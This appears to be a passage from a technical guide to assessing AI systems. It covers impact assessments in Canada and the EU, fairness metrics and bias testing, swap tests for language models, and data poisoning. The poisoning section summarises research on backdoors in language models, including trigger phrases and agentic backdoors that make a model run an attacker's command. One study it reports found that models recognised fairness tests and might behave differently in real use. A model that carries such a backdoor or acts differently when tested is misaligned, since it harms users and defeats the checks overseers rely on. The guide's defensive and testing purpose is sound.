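Eighteen of the 30 points came from questions about data. Using personal information, combining several sources and connecting to other IT systems added four points each. The effects on claimants' rights, equality, health and economic interests added one point each, because the department rated all of them "little to no impact". The department also answered that claimants are not particularly vulnerable and that the stakes are not very high, though both answers are debatable for people who have lost their jobs.

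The department describes the main harm in a single sentence, which says the worst case is that the model marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant is entitled to more money. It reports that the model identifies no-change claims accurately "at a rate of 90%", but that could mean two things. If 90% of the claims marked "no change" really need none, then for every 100,000 of them the department closed, 10,000 would have needed a change, and some of those claimants would be owed money. If the model finds 90% of all no-change claims, readers can't tell from the figure how many underpaid people it misses.

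The department does have safeguards: staff check a random sample of the "no change" claims by hand, officers recalculate if a claimant asks, and people can challenge a decision. But the department does not have to give notice when it uses a Level I system, so a claimant may never learn that there was a reason to ask. The department consulted its own legal, privacy and policy staff, among others, but nobody outside government.

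Several answers are careless. The department pasted the same paragraph about reducing the backlog into six answers, including three where it should have justified its impact ratings. It scored risk points for saying that the system connects to other IT systems, then claimed a mitigation point for saying that it connects to none. It answered that the algorithm would not be difficult to explain, but also that the system cannot produce reasons for its recommendations.

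An outside reader would probably have caught these problems before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to check the questionnaire answers first, and to go no further until the department has dealt with any discrepancy that calls for an update. But peer review is compulsory only from Level II, so the department's own answers determined whether anyone independent would check them. Correcting the contradictions might not have changed the outcome, since Level I now runs to about 42 points. A sample of Level I assessments should go to reviewers anyway, because otherwise departments have little reason to fear being caught with a score that is too low.

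### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU's FRIA uses written descriptions instead of points. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* gives its six elements in paragraph 1, which a bank that scores loan applications could fill in along these lines:

1. **The process in which the deployer will use the system.** The bank traces an application from its website through the model to an underwriter or a letter.
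2. **The period and frequency of use.** The model will score every application for a personal loan for the next three years.
3. **The people and groups likely to be affected.** These include applicants, joint borrowers and, more specifically, recent immigrants with short credit histories.
4. **The specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the provider's information.** If the provider's instructions warn that accuracy falls for short credit histories, the bank works out how many good borrowers it might refuse as a result.
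5. **Human oversight, according to the instructions for use.** The bank states which refusals an underwriter will review and whether the underwriter can overrule the model.
6. **What happens if the risks materialise.** The bank names who can suspend the model, who oversees it and how an applicant can complain.

Only the fourth element deals with the harm itself. Article 27 provides no scale for rating that harm and sets no level of risk at which the deployer must stop. A bank could complete all six elements honestly, conclude that the model will often refuse good borrowers, and still satisfy the article. Other laws, such as those against discrimination, might forbid the model.

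Deployers will soon have an official form. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a draft on 16 November 2026. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft follows Article 27(1), with questions to guide deployers through each element. A draft explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, and the Commission also plans an online version.

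Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try the template on one of their systems. ENNHRI (2025), the European network of national human rights institutions, had asked for meaningful public consultation while the template was being developed. The Commission is now consulting on the form, but that does not oblige a bank to consult its applicants when it fills the form in. A bank can start drafting now under the six headings, which come from the law and are unlikely to change.

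### What a better template can do

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, requires organisations to consider how their AI systems may affect individuals and societies. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, adds guidance on how to do this, including when to assess, what to document and how to connect the result to the organisation's other risk management. It is a useful checklist for organisations that have no prescribed form to follow.

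Bogucka and colleagues tested whether a carefully designed template helps. They began with the AI Act, the US AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, then revised their template in sessions with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts. The final version covers the system's use, the teams behind it, risks, mitigation, benefits and governance. Two practitioners filled it in by responding to 32 statements about a real meeting-assistant app.

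Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared the finished report with a generic one about the same app. They rated the finished report more complete and broader in the impacts it covered, and found both easy to use. They rated it least complete for the AI Act, the only one of the three frameworks that is law. Participants also wanted expert help, and one compliance expert thought the biggest challenge was making sure teams had the skills to do the assessment.

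These results show what 13 readers thought of two documents. The reports had nearly the same content, apart from the new one's section on benefits, so the study mostly tested how the information was arranged. It couldn't show whether authors who use the template find more harms. All eight practitioners worked at the company that developed the app, and the researchers left involving marginalised groups to future work. They also warn that staff may be afraid to report negative impacts, and changing the layout would not remove that fear.

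Six participants asked for tools that would fill in the report automatically. Software that suggests overlooked groups or harms could help an author who is stuck. But if it also writes the justifications, it could produce a more convincing version of the Canadian department's pasted paragraph.

### Who questions the author

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst explains why firms will always have some control over the result of an assessment. Impact assessments are most useful when a system's effects are uncertain and outsiders cannot study them. In those cases, only the people who built the system know enough to assess it. They choose what to investigate and how to describe it, and their employer wants to make a profit and avoid lawsuits. A lender that writes "this model may discriminate" creates evidence that a rejected applicant could use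 in court.

Selbst therefore expects that assessments will not easily make firms consider social harms early, at least at first. He still supports them because they are also meant to create a record from which regulators can learn, and even an incomplete record can do that. Over time, he thinks, the paperwork could help make accountability a normal part of the industry's culture.

His argument concerns private firms, but the Employment Insurance assessment suggests that the problem extends to government. The department had no profit to protect, yet its answers were vague where they most needed to be specific. The case also supports Selbst's defence of records. Anyone can find the contradictions in the assessment because Canada requires departments to publish their final results, whereas Article 27 itself requires deployers only to notify the regulator.

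*Assembling Accountability* (2021), a report by Moss, Watkins and colleagues published by the research institute Data & Society, argues that an assessment creates accountability only if its author has to answer to a forum. A forum is an outside body, such as a regulator or a court, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

One reply is that a forum still depends on what the firm chooses to reveal. Another concerns who would staff it. Selbst doubts that a market of private assessors would solve the problem, because the companies they assess would pay them and they would want a reputation for being easy to work with. To limit such conflicts, Canada's peer review guide advises departments to choose outside reviewers, to treat payment as a possible conflict of interest, and to be wary of two departments reviewing each other's work. It also suggests allowing one to three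 months for a review.

These are good reasons to give a forum public funding and access to documents, but they don't justify leaving authors to assess their own work. Canada's reviewers fall short of a full forum because they can only recommend changes, which a department may reject if it explains why. In the EU, the regulator receives the finished FRIA, but Article 27 does not require the regulator's approval before launch. Until a regulator's approval is required, a hospital or bank can set up a modest forum itself by asking two people from outside the project, one of them a patient or borrower representative, to question the author before anyone approves the system. It can then attach their questions and the answers to the analysis.

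## Testing for bias between demographic groups

In a bias test, testers repeat the accuracy measurements for each group of people and compare the results. *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, a guide from the open-source software project Fairlearn, divides the work into four steps: identify the types of harm, identify the groups, quantify the harms and compare them across the groups. If there is a gap, someone then has to find the cause, try to fix it and test again.

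### Choosing the groups

The protected attributes are a starting list, and the impact analysis should add groups that matter for the particular system. For driving software, these include people outside the vehicle, such as children and wheelchair users, whom its sensors may detect less reliably.

Testers also need to check intersections, which are groups defined by two or more attributes. Suppose a ward score has a sensitivity of 70% for Black women and white men, and 90% for Black men and white women. If each of the four groups has the same number of true cases, sensitivity is 80% for women, men, Black patients and white patients. Testers who checked only race and sex separately would miss the 20-point difference.

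The number of intersections grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups, some of which may contain very few people. Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* recommends reporting the number of people beside every result. It also helps to choose a short list of intersections before seeing any results, with a reason for each, and to treat surprising results for other intersections as leads to follow up.

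### Obtaining sensitive data

Comparing a model's results across ethnic groups requires knowing, or at least estimating, each person's ethnicity. A model can still be biased when ethnicity is removed from its inputs, because a postcode or medical history can carry much of the same information. Hospitals often record ethnicity, but lenders often don't, and some US lenders estimate it from names and addresses.

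EU data protection law gives special protection to genetic data, some biometric data, and information about ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not included, so a bank can usually test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary rules. The AI Act used to permit only providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data for bias testing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended that permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Its recitals explain that deployers can also cause bias, and that bias can arise in systems that are not high-risk.

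Article 4a of the EU AI Act requires an organisation to show that other data would not be adequate and to prevent other parties from accessing the data. The organisation must also set technical limits on reuse, pseudonymise the data, document who has access, and record why the processing was strictly necessary. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

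The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to use an outside auditor. A cautious bank could run the auditor's code on its own computers and give the auditor only the totals. The deletion rule affects retesting, so the bank should plan the retest before it declares the bias corrected.

The permission is already in force, as the law firm Orrick explains in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), although most high-risk duties start later. But a deployer that doesn't want to know about a gap between groups can still choose not to look for one, unless another law requires a test.

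### Four measures and one example

Suppose a lender tests a model on 4,000 past loans, so it knows who repaid. Group A has 1,000 borrowers, of whom 30% defaulted, and Group B has 3,000, of whom 10% defaulted. The model gives each borrower one of four risk scores, and the lender plans to refuse anyone who scores 60%.

| Predicted risk | Group A borrowers | Group A defaults | Group B borrowers | Group B defaults |
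|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (refuse) | 350 | 210 | 350 | 210 |
| 20% | 410 | 82 | 250 | 50 |
| 5% | 140 | 7 | 400 | 20 |
| 1% | 100 | 1 | 2,000 | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **300** | **3,000** | **300** |

A true case here is a borrower who defaulted, and a false positive is a good borrower whom the lender would refuse. The common measures give conflicting answers:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Result |
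|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | Group's approval rate / highest group's approval rate | 65.0% approved | 88.3% approved | 0.74, below four-fifths |
| Equal sensitivity | True positives / all true cases, the same in each group | 210 / 300 = 70% | 210 / 300 = 70% | Met |
| Equalized odds | Sensitivity and false positive rate both the same in each group | False positive rate 140 / 700 = 20% | False positive rate 140 / 2,700 = 5.2% | Not met |
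| Calibration by group | Observed risk = predicted risk at every score, in each group | 60%, 20%, 5%, 1% | 60%, 20%, 5%, 1% | Met |

The four-fifths rule treats a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. US federal agencies set it out in 1978 guidelines on hiring, and people now use it as a rough check elsewhere. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a teaching guide, warns that satisfying this kind of measure does not directly imply compliance with discrimination law in the EU or the United States.

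The ratio also depends on which outcome the tester counts as favourable. If a score of 60% led to free debt advice instead of a refusal, 35% of group A and 11.7% of group B would benefit. The ratio would be 0.33, and group B would be the disadvantaged one. The ratio can also hide large differences in rare outcomes. If a lender refuses 2% of one group and 1% of another, the approval ratio is 0.99, although people in the first group are twice as likely to be refused.

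### Why the measures conflict

The lender's model is perfectly calibrated and equally sensitive for both groups, yet a borrower who would repay is almost four times as likely to be refused in group A as in the other group. This happens because the groups default at different rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) sets out the identity behind this result.

Take a group of N people, and let p be the base rate, the share who are true cases.

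1. The model correctly flags sensitivity × p × N people.
2. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, so there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false flags for every right one.
3. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false flags divided by the (1 − p) × N people who are not true cases.

Putting these together, N cancels out:

**FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity**

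In the example, PPV is 0.6 and sensitivity is 0.7 for both groups, which leaves only the base rate to differ:

- Group A: 0.30 / 0.70 × 0.40 / 0.60 × 0.70 = 20%
- Group B: 0.10 / 0.90 × 0.40 / 0.60 × 0.70 = 5.2%

If two groups have different base rates, a model cannot give them the same PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate unless its flags are never wrong or it catches nobody. A better model makes the conflict smaller. If PPV rose to 0.9 in both groups, the false positive rates would fall to 3.3% and 0.9%.

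The lender could set a stricter threshold for group B and also refuse its borrowers at 20%. Group B's false positive rate would rise to 12.6%, closer to group A's. But its sensitivity would rise to 87% and its PPV would fall to 43%, so these two measures would no longer match group A's. The lender would also refuse 200 more good borrowers in group B without approving any more borrowers in group A. Using different thresholds for different groups may also be illegal.

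Chouldechova studied a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to be rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. In those records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had reoffended. If PPV and sensitivity were equal for both groups, this difference in reoffending alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

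### Which measure suits which decision

The choice depends mainly on what happens to the people the system flags. Sensitivity should come first if a flag brings help, as on a hospital ward, and the false positive rate should come first if it brings a penalty, such as a refused loan. Chouldechova shows that when everyone rated high-risk gets the same extra penalty, the average penalty for people who did nothing to deserve it differs between groups by the size of the penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a wrongful refusal costs a borrower £1,000, borrowers who would have repaid lose an average of £200 each in group A and £52 in group B.

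Equalized odds makes sense when false positives and false negatives both do serious harm. Calibration matters most when someone reads the score as a probability, such as a doctor weighing a 20% risk against the side effects of a drug, or an insurer setting a price. If patients in one group scored 20% but their actual risk was 30%, the doctor would undertreat them without knowing it.

People who defend calibration argue that different error rates can reflect real differences in risk, and that equalising them may mean ignoring useful information. Critics reply that a score's accuracy for the group as a whole doesn't help an innocent defendant. This argument is about who should bear the harm from mistakes, so the identity can't settle it. Chouldechova similarly describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

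Equal selection rates are harder to justify for clinical decisions. A ward score that flagged equal shares of 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds would be a poor one, and even a perfect model would have unequal rates if the groups had different base rates. Chouldechova considers the measure better suited to hiring and university admissions. But it doesn't use the recorded outcomes, so a large gap in selection rates is still a reason to investigate if testers suspect that those outcomes are biased.

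An assessor should choose the main measure before the test, explain the choice, and report the other measures too. It also helps to set a minimum for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 75%, because a developer could meet a requirement for equality alone by making the system worse for the group it serves best.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 40 older Black women in a hospital's test data deteriorated, and a ward score flagged 32 of them. Its measured sensitivity for that group is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result) runs from roughly 65% to 90%, so the score might miss anywhere from one in ten to one in three of the older Black women who deteriorate.

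Comparing two groups adds uncertainty. If the score caught 352 of 400 other patients, or 88%, the gap is 8 percentage points. The interval runs from about −5 to +21 points, so the score could work slightly better for older Black women or far worse. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* warns that the noise from both groups accumulates in a difference or ratio, and that looking at intersections of demographic groups makes this worse.

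Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 points either way in one demographic group takes roughly 250 true cases from that group. In the Yale data on ward scores, 4.6% of stays ended in deterioration, so a test would need about 5,400 stays from the group. A small hospital can combine several years of records, pool results with other hospitals, or ask the provider for larger tests. If there are still too few cases, the report should state that the test could not settle the question for that group, because leaving the group out would hide the gap in the evidence.

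A finding of "no statistically significant difference" is weak reassurance when the groups are small, because a test with few people can miss even large gaps. It is better to decide beforehand what gap would be acceptable, say 5 points, and then check whether the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. The 8-point gap above would fail this check.

Testing many groups increases the risk of finding a gap where none exists. If testers make 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real gaps exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. Standard corrections for multiple comparisons reduce these false alarms but also make real gaps harder to detect.

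### What the software does and leaves undone

Three free Python toolkits can do most of these calculations.

| Toolkit | What it computes | What the user must still decide | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Accuracy and error measures by group and intersection, with counts and confidence intervals | Groups, outcome, measure and acceptable gap | Active, with version 0.14.0 in June 2026 |
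| AI Fairness 360 | A wider set, including inequality between individuals and searches for badly served subgroups | The same, from a longer list of measures | Little sign of activity, with the latest listed release in April 2024 |
| Aequitas | Every confusion-matrix measure for each group, with ratios between groups and charts | The same, with the group data already sorted into categories | No newer release than version 1.0.0, from January 2024 |

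Fairlearn is the safest choice for a new project. Its developers are already documenting version 0.15. AI Fairness 360, which began at IBM, had only two code changes in a year, according to Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a snapshot from around 2025. Users may also find it confusing to choose among its measures, according to its documentation. The formulas don't go out of date, but an old package may stop working with newer versions of Python. The dates come from piwheels' *fairlearn* and *aif360*, which list package releases, and from Snyk's *aequitas*.

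All three also include methods for reducing bias, such as changing the training data or the thresholds. None can determine whether a hospital has chosen the right groups or whether its records are correct.

Metrics with similar names are also easy to confuse. PyPI's *Aequitas* page defines "predicted positive rate" as the share of all flagged people who belong to a group, and uses "predicted prevalence" for the share of a group that is flagged. In the lender example, the predicted positive rate is 50% for each group, because each accounts for 350 of the 700 refusals. The predicted prevalence is 35% for group A and only 11.7% for group B.

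### When the recorded outcome is biased

Every measure except the selection rate compares the model's output with a recorded outcome, called the label. If the label is wrong more often for one group, a biased model can pass the test. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes the best-known example, a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care.

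Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Its users treated high predicted cost as a sign of serious illness. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients to whom the algorithm gave the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this disparity would raise the proportion of patients selected for extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

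The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a calibration test against cost would have found little wrong. The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with a different measure of need, based on patients' chronic illnesses.

Assessors can look for bias in the label by asking who or what produced it. In the Yale comparison of ward scores, for example, the label depended partly on transfers to intensive care. If doctors are slower to transfer one group's patients, some sick people in that group will count as healthy, and a score that overlooks them will seem accurate. Assessors could check a sample of records by hand or repeat the comparison using another sign of illness, such as a blood test result. Lenders have a similar problem because they know the outcome only for people they approved.

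### Finding the cause and retesting

Different causes of bias need different remedies. A group may have too few examples in the training data, which more data can help to fix. An input may be less accurate for some people, as when an oxygen sensor reads too high for patients with darker skin, and changing the model's decision threshold won't correct those readings. Records may also be missing, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor has a shorter history for the model to use.

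Testers can help identify the cause of a gap between groups by counting missing values in each group, running the model without a suspect input, and checking whether the gap disappears among people with similar records. If the model is well calibrated for both groups but their error rates differ, different base rates are a likely explanation, and the organisation has to decide whether calibration or equal error rates matter more. Lenders can also look for another model that predicts about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

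After a fix, the testers should repeat the whole test on fresh data, including for the groups that had no problem before. A team that keeps adjusting a model until one set of records looks fair may have fitted it to chance patterns in those records. The report should include the results from before and after the fix, and any loss of accuracy for other groups.

### Swap tests for language models

A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests treatment allows a test that would be impossible with real patients. Testers can change only the words that identify the patient, leave every clinical detail alone, and see whether the advice changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, shows how to build the pairs:

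1. Write or select a case, and keep the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medicines and allergies fixed.
2. Change the stated gender and the first name, and exclude conditions such as pregnancy where the swap would make no clinical sense.
3. Change the gender alone, then the name alone (for example, from Keisha to Aaliyah), to see which of them matters.
4. Add a version with the name and gender removed but the age kept.

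The testers then run each version several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites a study of one clinical system in which 8.7% of repeated pairs gave different answers. The figure ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs. If swapping a patient's race changes 10% of answers and repeating the same prompt changes 9%, there is little evidence of bias. Testers should still check whether the changes favour one group, since random changes would mostly cancel out.

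The largest well-known study of this kind is Omar and colleagues' 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a press release from their institution, Mount Sinai. They compared the models' answers with doctors' judgements and with the models' answers to the same cases without a background.

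The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for cases labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended more CT and MRI scans for patients labelled as high-income, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025), which cites the paper's abstract. The differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, the models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. Some later accounts, such as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, instead use the same figure to compare these groups with other groups. Instructions meant to reduce the bias helped in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

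A follow-up by some of the same researchers found effects in the opposite direction. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, gave 12 models 100 invented cases, each in a neutral version and 33 labelled ones. The researchers asked five yes-or-no questions about each version and repeated everything ten times, for 2.04 million answers. Compared with the neutral version, the models referred Black transgender women for mental health care 12.2 percentage points less often and homeless patients 7.7 points less often. They recommended brain scans 4 points more often for low-income patients. The gaps narrowed when the case notes made the diagnosis clearer.

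The two studies used different models and illnesses, so they don't contradict each other. But a hospital can't assume that a bias found in one task will appear in another, or even that it will favour the same people. Detailed notes may help, though emergency staff often have to decide before they have them.

Two other 2026 studies looked at race and gender, without labels such as homelessness, and found much less bias. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain cases, with four races and two sexes. After correction, none of their 1,386 comparisons in the main model panel showed a difference, and every gap in estimated pain was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. Their results for opioids were less certain, and in a smaller part of the study they could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

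The choice of model made far more difference. One configuration offered a white male patient the high opioid dose in 6% of its answers, while another offered the same patient that dose in 93%. A hospital therefore needs to test the exact version and settings it plans to use, and test again when the supplier changes them.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) changed only the names in hiring, lending and triage cases. Across 40,726 requests to five models, none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple comparisons. They also planted artificial gaps in the triage results to check that their method could find them. It measured a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. Any tester could easily copy this check, which shows how much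 bias a test could miss when it finds none.

Their study also shows how a test can mislead. The models ranked four applications equally when only the names differed, and when asked openly, they usually described the task as a test of fairness or bias. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use, so Vohra and Ravikiran also disguised the comparison by including applications of varying quality. Even then, being listed first affected an applicant's rank about as much as any demographic difference they measured.

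These studies suggest that recent models' answers often differ little by race or gender in simple, structured tasks, but that social labels can still change their advice when a case is ambiguous. Hospitals should include those labels in their tests, and clinicians need to review any differences in advice because some may be justified. Homelessness, for example, can be a good reason to keep a patient in hospital overnight.

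A swap test can show that a label changed the answer but not why, as *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* points out. The test also can't detect bias that enters through the clinical data. Changing "Black" to "white" in the notes doesn't correct a false oxygen reading, and the model may give the same wrong advice for both versions. To find that error, the hospital has to compare the model's advice with what happened to real patients in each group.

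## Testing for data poisoning

Training data can also be wrong because an attacker has deliberately changed them, which is called poisoning. A ward score trained on poisoned data might be less accurate for everyone, or miss deterioration in one group of patients. It might also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an unusual combination of test results.

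*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guide to attacks on AI, explains that poisoning is difficult because the attacker needs some control over the training process. But it also lists real cases. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after Twitter users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Spammers sent millions of emails trying to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted altered ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, which then misclassified them. All three systems kept learning from what users sent them. A fraud model that a bank retrains every week on customers' transactions is therefore more exposed than a hospital risk score trained once on old records.

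### Writing the threat model

A threat model states who might attack the system, what they can access, what they know and what they want. Testers should write it before choosing tests, because a test for one kind of attack can miss another completely.

Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy covers what an attacker may have access to: the training data (with or without the labels), the model itself, its source code, the inputs it receives after launch, or only the ability to query it. Who has this access depends on the system. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, identify radiology technicians, pathology staff and research coordinators, who can add false records as part of their normal work. A bank's customers can influence a fraud model through their own transactions. For a model trained on public web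 data, almost anyone might have access. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, cites an estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large public image dataset, would cost about $60.

In the taxonomy, an attack is "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the system, "black-box" if they know little or nothing, and "gray-box" if their knowledge is somewhere in between. Testing against white-box attacks is safer, since a former employee of the supplier may know a great deal about the system.

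The attacker may want to stop the system working properly, to get particular wrong outputs, or to extract private information. Poisoning mainly serves the first two aims:

| Attack | What the attacker wants | What an ordinary accuracy test shows |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | General failure | Usually a large drop in accuracy |
| Targeted poisoning | Wrong outputs for a few chosen cases or one group | Little, unless testers check those cases or that group |
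| Backdoor poisoning | Wrong outputs whenever a trigger is present | Usually nothing, because the test data don't contain the trigger |
| Model poisoning | Any of these, by changing the model directly | Depends on the aim |

Poisoning one group's data can look exactly like ordinary bias, so a tester who finds an unexplained gap between groups should ask who supplied the affected group's records.

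### How little poison is enough

Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers poisoned the training data with 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

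The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of their training text. In fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack. A provider therefore can't rely on a large dataset to make poisoned data harmless.

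Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models to operate a computer by typing commands, and tried to make them run an attacker's program. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and kept all the later training data clean.

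The backdoor survived, and in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, 92.7% of prompts with the more effective kind of trigger produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 13.1% in the smallest model. General ability tests did not reveal the backdoor, since the largest poisoned models scored 58.5% and a clean one 58.3%. An attacker normally has to get the trigger into the system's inputs after launch. Here the victim would supply it, because the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that could already exist on their computer.

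This attack used about 240 times as much poisoned text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005%, roughly the same amount of text as those documents, the attack still worked, but much less often. Complicated behaviours may need more poison than simple ones.

Alber and colleagues studied false medical information without a trigger in a 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechSpot, they used GPT-3.5 to write convincing misinformation on 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, then substituted it for some of the text in The Pile, a public training dataset. When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Poisoning did not cause all of these errors, since a clean model also makes mistakes. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones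 on five standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on benchmark scores would not have noticed the poisoning.

The researchers estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. This assumes that the attacker has to poison a fixed percentage of the text. Souly and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption for backdoors. It may be more reasonable for misinformation, because the clean data includes true claims about a drug that counteract the false ones, but nothing that contradicts a made-up trigger.

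Hospital records and loan tables are more like the data behind most systems in these sectors. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) attacked models that use hospital records to predict deaths. Their trigger was the pattern of missing measurements, so a tester who only checked whether the recorded values were plausible could overlook it. Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies, concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise healthcare AI, and estimated that hospitals would often take 6 to 12 months to notice. However, their attack scenarios are hypothetical, and the best evidence that dataset size hardly affects the number of poisoned samples an attack needs comes from language models. Testers should therefore not assume that fewer than 250 poisoned samples are harmless to an X-ray model, or that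 250 are enough to compromise it.

In finance, *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) includes credit data among its tests, some of which use only two poisoned rows. Tabular foundation models read a table of labelled examples each time they make a prediction, instead of training on it beforehand. A lender that uses one has to protect that table as carefully as training data, even after launch.

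### Tracing where everything came from

The assessor starts by listing every source of data and labels, and every component that someone else trained. For each one, the assessor should record who created it, how it reached the developer, and who could have changed it on the way. The people who could tamper with the data may differ from those who could tamper with the labels. On a hospital ward, for example, the pulse readings may come from a monitor, while the label "deteriorated" depends on a doctor's decision to transfer the patient.

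The provider should let as few people as possible edit both records and labels, and the system should log every change. Bulk changes should need a second person's approval. If a model learns continuously, the provider can hold new data back for checking before each retraining.

The provider should also record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An assessor can recalculate the hash to confirm that the data and model are the same ones the provider approved. But a matching hash can't show that the contents were true when the hash was recorded. If a technician enters false readings during a normal shift and the file is hashed afterwards, the hash will still match.

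A hospital or bank that buys a finished model usually has to ask its supplier for this information. If the supplier won't say where a component came from, the assessor should record its origin as unknown and count that as a risk.

### Why spot checks are weak

Suppose an attacker has poisoned 250 records in a training set of one million, and a reviewer checks a random sample of 1,000. The chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned record is:

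**1 − (1 − 250 / 1,000,000)^1,000 = 22%**

The reviewer would need to check about 12,000 records to raise the chance to 95%, assuming they recognise every poisoned record they see. If they recognise only one in ten, they would need to check about 120,000. Some poisoned records are especially hard to recognise because the attacker has altered only the example and left it with a correct label.

Tracing records to their sources can make sampling much more efficient. If all 250 poisoned records came from one clinic that supplied 20,000, a sample of about 240 from that clinic would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But the reviewer has to know which clinic to suspect. If 50 clinics each supplied 20,000 records, checking 240 from every clinic would bring the total sample back to 12,000.

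### Screening the data for anomalies

Software can check every record, but it needs a criterion for which ones to flag. Two well-known methods, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use a neural network's activations, which are the lists of numbers it produces internally as it processes each record. Records that the network processes in similar ways have similar activations.

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 X-rays labelled "no pneumonia". In 250 of them, the patient actually has pneumonia, but an attacker has changed the label and added a small mark to the image. The lungs can't explain those labels, so the network learns to rely on the mark, and the 250 images end up with unusual activations. Spectral signatures can find them as follows:

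1. Take all the records with the same label and average their activations.
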